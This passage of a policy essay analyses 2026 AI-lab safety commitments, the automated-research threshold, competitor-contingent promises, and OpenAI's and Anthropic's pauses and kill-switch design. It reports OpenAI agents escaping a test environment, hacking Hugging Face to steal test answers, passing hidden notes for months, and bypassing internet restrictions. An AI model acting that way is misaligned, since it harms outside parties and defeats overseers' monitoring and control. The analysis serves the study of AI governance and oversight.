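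The collective-action argument justifies some of this gap better than the rest. Costly security slows a company down while careless rivals go ahead, and it achieves less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from someone else. Controls on a chief executive, by contrast, work just as well whether or not other companies have them, although rivals' conduct may affect how much Anthropic can afford to spend on them.

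The fourth row also includes a direct reward for joining a credible industry-wide safety regime, one of the few in the policy. Developers in such a regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves, so each would have fewer attackers to defend against.

Anthropic reports meeting at least one of its roadmap goals early. In February it aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September. This is some evidence that public goals can help work progress, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

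### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's strongest promises that depend on competitors apply only to models that cross the fourth threshold. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had been hard to apply.

There are now two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, which Anthropic defines as observing or expecting "double the rate of progress".

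Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, giving a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is 81-fold in a single year. Because this progress compounds, an 18-fold year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

The example also shows why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is something different. If computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

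The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to mark the start of recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps build more capable AI.

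Much of this depends on a comparison with a world in which researchers had no AI to help them, which nobody can observe. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR used figures in Anthropic's private version to calculate a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

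METR also ran a longer investigation with access to internal data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which is that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too wide to show whether the rate has doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

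Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings to investors show how quickly its position changed. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it wrote that the company had met the threshold. This was compatible with the earlier judgment because it was based on expected future models and Anthropic's overall rate of progress, not on anything observed in current models. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy on the eve of the share sale, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

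Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would respond late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

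The episode gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. The threshold carried no general promise to pause, and Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold before the data required it to. But other explanations are possible, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus and METR had published its findings five days earlier. The declaration also required much less of Anthropic than an equivalent finding might have under the old policy.

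### What Appendix A promises

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's promises about competitors. Only two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed the automated-research threshold.

One promise covers the case in which Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will develop one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival can end it by catching up.

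In a close race, Anthropic promises to match or exceed relevant competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and to delay its own work as needed until it does. The promise applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. The commitment is fully competitor-contingent because it binds Anthropic only while it is confident that these rivals are being careful too.

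The appendix also has a weaker promise, called "general upleveling", for models of any ability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold. It expects that it will often lack the information to know, and will then use its best judgment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions, as under the 2024 policy. The appendix does not require them to announce when a promise starts or stops applying.

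If one relevant rival falls short, the matching promise does not apply. Anthropic does not say that it will then lower its safeguards, and its own plans continue. But if it wants to justify going ahead partly because other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, it must follow a stricter procedure, though it does not have to pause. In its Risk Report, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

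Neither of the promises that require a delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless or cannot prove that it is careful, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the new policy. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, and it later postponed training its next model, which shows that it can delay when no promise requires it. Competitors still have no definite commitment to rely on in these cases.

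It is also unclear whether the November declaration brought Appendix A into force. The appendix refers to highly capable models, while Anthropic based the declaration on a trend and on models it had not built yet. A model expected soon could count as one Anthropic "will imminently develop", but the company did not name the models it had in mind or say when it expected them.

The requirement that every competitor be careful also weakens each one's incentive. In the earlier example with two developers, A's pledge gave B enough reason to pause if q − f was at least 1/3, where q is the chance that A detects B racing and f is the chance that A wrongly concludes that B is racing. Suppose A pauses only if it is also satisfied with several other rivals, and let R be the chance that all of them pass. B's conduct now changes what A does only when the others pass, so the condition becomes

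R × (q − f) ≥ 1/3.

The values q = 0.9 and f = 0.1 worked comfortably with two developers. With three other rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of passing, R is about 0.51 and the left side is 0.41, so B still pauses. If each has a 70 percent chance, the left side falls to 0.27 and B races. The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, since companies copy one another's safety practices. Demanding strong evidence of care also raises f, because a careful company that cannot prove its care gets treated as careless.

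*Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, makes this objection more bluntly. In June 2026, Tech Trenches had described another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, as one that "never has to be kept", because one rival never would slow down. That is a fair criticism of the matching promise, but it does not apply to the promise for when Anthropic is ahead, which does not require anyone else to be careful, or to upleveling, which requires only one careful rival.

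### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

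This clause rewards a rival for being both ahead and careful, and it would end the race between the two companies instead of only making it safer. But OpenAI judges whether the rival deserves help. A company that believes its own approach is the safest will seldom decide that a competitor qualifies, and it would have to make that decision when it had the most to lose by doing so.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to reduce its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

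In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, reasoning that they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers used them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not specify how it would confirm that a rival had not done so or how far it could then lower its own standards.

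Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. The 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, but according to GovAI, the company broadened it in the second version of the policy. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 removed the clause. As GovAI describes the change, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

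If developers could always see what their rivals were doing, "I will be careful if you are" and "I may relax if you do" could have the same effect, since under either promise a developer would be careful when its rival was and might not be otherwise. The promises differ when a developer can't tell what its rival is doing. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, and there is a 50 percent chance of finding out which. A developer that is careful only after confirming that its rival is careful will be careful a quarter of the time, while one that relaxes only after confirming that its rival is careless will be careful at least three quarters of the time. By this measure, Anthropic's old clause was the safer one.

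Permission to relax safeguards can also lower standards towards those of the least careful company, while a promise to copy better safeguards can raise them towards those of the most careful one. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 8, 8 and 3 out of 10. If the first two have a clause like OpenAI's, they may relax their safeguards but must stay more protective than the third developer, so both could fall to about 4. Nothing in the clause would bring them back up. If the third developer has instead promised to copy better safeguards that it can afford, the other two give it a reason to climb towards 8.

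A threat to relax could in principle deter carelessness, as A's threat to race did in the earlier example. This works only if the rival expects to lose something when the other company relaxes. A developer that is already careless may welcome lower standards across the industry, because they make its own conduct look normal. The public would also bear much of the harm meant to punish the rival. These clauses make more sense as ways to limit a company's losses than as threats. They also give a careless rival a reason to hide its conduct, so that the others stay slow.

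### Whether a revisable promise is a commitment

In May 2025, TIME pointed out in *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that companies could change or abandon such policies at will, and that breaking one carried no outside penalty beyond damage to a company's reputation. After Anthropic changed its policy, some critics concluded that the policy had never been a commitment, because Anthropic could rewrite it at will. Others said that it was a commitment and that Anthropic broke it. These complaints are in tension because they disagree about whether there was a commitment to break.

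Mowshowitz takes the second view of the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He also thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep them. In a second post under the same title, he calls the replacement "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, it is asking readers to trust its judgment.

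Defenders of the change reply that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text warned it might loosen key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. They argue that people who thought the company was bound had misread the policy. GovAI accepts that the escape clause made every commitment conditional in principle, but adds that Anthropic gave the impression of being bound and failed to correct it. GovAI's account seems the fairest, because even a reader who found the clause would have had little reason, before Anthropic invoked it, to expect the company to drop the whole promise.

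Critics also disagreed about Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 but was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. One said that he, unlike other employees, had always been clear and consistent about how far the policy bound the company. Another disagreed, pointing out that he had written a paper promoting "if-then commitments".

GovAI's analysts also disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but they came to view it more favourably. They saw three choices for a company that could not build adequate safeguards in time: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They were also less worried than others about losing the promise,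 partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. That helps to defend the revision, but it also supports much of the critics' point about the original policy. If well-informed observers did not expect Anthropic to pause, the promise did little to reassure rivals.

A promise can be revisable without being empty. People plan around laws even though legislatures can repeal them. But a company subject to a law cannot repeal it on its own, while Anthropic's board can still change the policy after consulting the Trust. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but it has no veto over the policy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust anyway.

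Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy and record what changed, but it may do so on the day the version takes effect. Outsiders can see that it has withdrawn a promise, though perhaps too late to object. A fixed notice period would make the policy more reliable without making it permanent. GovAI suggests other promises that would not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain level of ability.

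Critics have also proposed judging the new policy by whether Anthropic meets its own recommendations for the industry. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic describes these as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account anything less is not enough. He cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet them even while it leads the field, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. Anthropic can reply that no single company can make the whole industry safe, but that reply is weakest when the company is ahead. Anthropic partly accepts this in Appendix A, which requires a strong argument for safety in that case.

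Other companies' reactions may matter more than the wording. GovAI lists 11 developers that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. It worries that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report. That would make it harder for Anthropic to get strong evidence that all its rivals are careful, and its matching promise would be less likely to apply.

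## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in the second half of 2026 without a promise from their rivals to do the same. OpenAI stopped training after its models got out of their test environments. Anthropic postponed its next model, though it said nothing had gone wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by an "autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood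 Research, to help investigate.

Accounts differ on how many agents took part. Hugging Face first reported one. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* counted two and identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a stronger unreleased model. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) described a larger group that collaborated by leaving one another messages. These accounts are compatible because an agent is a running copy of a trained model with tools and a task. Two models can therefore run as a large number of agents, and the victim may see them as one attacker.

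The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed it first, and OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, a week after it began. A pause that depends on an incident can't start until somebody notices it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already included a rule for very dangerous models. It defines two levels of ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards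 that would meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several safety experts thought the July incident had already met this condition. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project believed that a plain reading pointed to a Critical rating, but conceded that the flaws the models exploited might not cover "all severity levels". That doubt affects only the first definition. Under the second, the question would be whether the strategy was new and the targets well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and said it was conducting a review.

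In an earlier dispute over the High level, in February, critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or works against it. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The framework gives some support to both sides, because it mentions such autonomy when describing the risk but does not make it a condition in the list of required safeguards. The models in the July attack reportedly worked by themselves for days, so OpenAI's defence would be hard to use again. Schelling's worry about vague terms applies here, since the company that had to provide the safeguards also decided what the terms meant.

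### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, had already reported that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its tests had missed. Managers seem to have decided on both pauses themselves, since OpenAI had not rated any model Critical.

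Astra, a different model that had no part in the attack, triggered the written rule on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. Suspicion was enough for OpenAI to act, as it had been for Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

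Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required. The framework requires a halt, but only until OpenAI has "specified" the necessary standards, which a company could do by writing a document. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and OpenAI judges whether they do.

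On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra remained on hold, while smaller training runs and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

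The framework explains the restrictions on Astra much better than the two-week stop, which also covered other models. OpenAI described the stop as a decision to take the time it needed. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though in its post it named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

OpenAI did not publish a test that it had to pass before resuming. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, test them with its own attacks and extend its monitoring. Before July, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring, which continues after the pause, needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, so a rival without such monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work on the same hardware.

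### The September pause

In August, OpenAI introduced a 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts that relied on staff to pause the activity. By September, the company also expected some runs to stop automatically.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training exercise obtained limited internet access it was not supposed to have and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the automatic stop failed, leaving staff confused about whether the run should have ended. They stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

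OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the first assumption proved false, managers paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models. They also permanently abandoned the affected training run, although its reward system had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

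The existing procedure covered the single run and worked badly. Managers chose the wider pause, and this time they said it would end once they had confirmed that they had closed the gap and then tested the system further. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

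OpenAI said it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is a weaker assurance than the original assumption that there was no route at all. OpenAI also decided for itself that it had done enough. In late October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Training had resumed three weeks earlier, so the findings came too late for the public to use them to challenge the restart.

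A pause that follows an incident is easier to justify and to end, because the company has something definite to fix. It is also weaker evidence of restraint, because a company whose models have just broken into another firm has legal and commercial reasons to repair its systems, even if it cares little about larger dangers. And if any incident they discover can stop valuable work, managers have a reason not to look very hard. OpenAI acted against that incentive when it extended its monitoring, since it will now find incidents it would previously have missed.

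### Halt orders, safety cases and stage reviews

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. A job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an ID number. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the output ends.

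The longest delay between the order and the stop is 35 seconds. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* attributes this delay to a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the system can handle heavy traffic. Model output also stops if Control Room fails.

The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and in September most of the delay came before that. The August procedure allowed up to an hour for raising and assessing an alert, so 35 seconds adds only about one percent. Control Room saves much more time if a monitor triggers the stop directly, or if staff stop the job first and investigate afterwards.

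OpenAI can do this fairly often because a false alarm only loses some work on one job. In the example with two developers, a false alarm sent one company racing ahead of the other. An automatic stop that acts only on a company's own work doesn't set off a race like that, and it gives a rival no reason to strike first.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the wider procedure. A model starts in research, then moves to employee use and may later go to outside customers, with a safety review required before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how far it can trust the model. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. As a model gains access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the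 surrounding system.

An if-then commitment lets work continue until somebody finds a dangerous ability, whereas a stage review holds the model at its current stage until somebody accepts that it is safe enough to move on, even if the results are unclear. This is an improvement if the reviewers are demanding, but OpenAI still chooses the reviewers and the standard. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, "may" review these decisions. The September safety case also shows that a plausible argument can rest on an assumption that nobody has tested hard enough.

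### Anthropic's delays without an incident

On 30 November Amodei followed his September call for a slower pace with a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. But he thinks they need to slow down enough to manage the most dangerous period.

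Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the systems became without knowing how serious these issues were.

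Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the release pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Neither this pause nor the pretraining delay has a published threshold for ending it. The release pause was at most a few weeks old, since Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

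Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. These figures assume that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November and that its rivals did not slow down.

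A delay without an incident can be better evidence of restraint than a delay after a breach, since the company has no obvious repair to make. But outsiders have to trust the company's claim that it would otherwise have gone ahead. OpenAI's September pause was easier to understand because the public knew what had failed and what the company had promised to fix.

The third step is the 14-day waiting period. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, the wait applies to each model that advances the frontier and covers only research meant to improve later models. Safety work is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and could also drop it because the rule is voluntary.

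### The proposed legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next one.

The wait is one of five proposals in the essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* describes the other four. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

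Unlike those thresholds, a fixed delay doesn't require a finding of danger. A company therefore gains nothing by running weak tests, and a regulator does not have to win a technical argument against a better-informed company while the model is already in use. The agency would need to use judgment to extend the delay, but only after the fixed period had given people time to collect evidence.

The wait still depends on definitions. "Advances the frontier" could mean better than Anthropic's previous model or better than anyone's, and a company slightly behind Google might claim that the second meaning exempted it. Because models become useful before their training ends, a company could also use an unfinished version to help with research and declare training complete later. The safety exemption is hard to apply too, because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning may help make the model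 both safer and more capable. An agency could write rules for these cases, but it would need people inside the company to check how staff were using each model.

### How much 14 days slows the loop

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If help from AI caused the whole increase, Anthropic's researchers would make 14 days of progress at the earlier rate, instead of 26.6, during 14 days with no AI at all. They would then need 12.6 ÷ 1.9, or about 6.6 days, at the faster rate to catch up. At the two ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, the loss would be 4.7 and 9 days.

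The real loss is probably much smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the old model makes them 1.9 times as fast and the new one would make them 2.3 times as fast, the loss is 14 × (1 − 1.9/2.3), or about 2.4 days per generation. It is even smaller if Anthropic would have spent part of that time testing the model anyway.

AI's contribution looks larger when measured by code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Progress did not speed up nearly as much, which suggests that other factors, such as computing power and the choice of experiments, limit research more than writing code does.

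The wait would matter more if the loop became faster. One sign of Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is a new generation of models every four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024. That implies a generation took about 140 days in 2024. Dividing by METR's 1.9 gives a rough estimate of 74 days per generation now, although this combines one company's schedule with another's rate of progress.

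| Waiting period | Share of a 74-day generation | Share of a 28-day generation | Most generations in a year if only the newest model can build the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19% | 50% | 26 |
| 60 days | 81% | 214% | 6 |
| 90 days | 122% | 321% | 4 |

A 14-day wait therefore does little to slow research that people still lead. It would limit a fully automated loop to 26 generations a year, but that is a high limit, and each generation could be a large step. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a much stronger limit. At 90 days, a model might not become available until after researchers had finished its successor without it. For the shorter wait, Amodei claims only that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

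OpenAI's experience gives mixed evidence on whether 14 days is long enough to study a model. Its testers found serious weaknesses in their own systems during an 11-day pause, and a few days of tests were enough to raise the alarm about Astra. But OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages for months before the July attack without staff noticing. A short wait works better for finding dangerous abilities that testers already know how to look for.

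### Objections and rivals' conduct

Safety experts cited by Common Dreams argued that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar said Congress should instead ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Amodei replies in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is another conditional promise, triggered by what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how they would learn they were wrong. He supports much of the plan but doubts its audits would have any effect, because a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and use another for its real decisions. He also objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while asking the industry to slow down.

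Other critics suspect a business motive. Scientific American pointed out that in June, Anthropic called for the option of a pause only days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, criticized the November essay, arguing that leading companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow and that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the regulators.

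The complaint about cost applies better to audits and embedded evaluators than to the waiting period. If the law used Anthropic's definition, only companies advancing the frontier would have to wait, not smaller ones catching up. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. These positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect Anthropic from competition or lawsuits, though a slower race could still benefit a company that had just gone public.

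The same feature supports the objection that the wait helps rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The releases show that a major competitor kept releasing models in the weeks when Anthropic was holding back, though they came before Amodei announced Anthropic's delays and so can't have been a response to the announcement. On China, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

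Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, raised the same problem about their own company's pauses. They wrote that OpenAI had lost ground by pausing, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes their proposal, under which developers would share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

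They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity takes fewer resources to measure than a model's ability to help make a weapon, but it is a poor trigger for different companies to share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. OpenAI published its models' scores to help develop a shared measure, but other developers cannot check them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

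## The dispute over whether one company should pause first

For much of 2026, people in AI argued about whether a company that fears a dangerous race should pause before its rivals do or wait until they can all pause together. OpenAI's complaint that it lost ground by pausing relates to this dispute.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. The signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not promise to slow down themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would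 create common knowledge, so that each signatory would know that the others were worried and that the others knew this too. He also wanted companies to start designing a way to coordinate before the government got involved.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

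1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic would take the first step alone, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. So it offered to go first on inspection, but slowing down mostly depended on others agreeing.

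Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

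### Alexander's case against stopping alone

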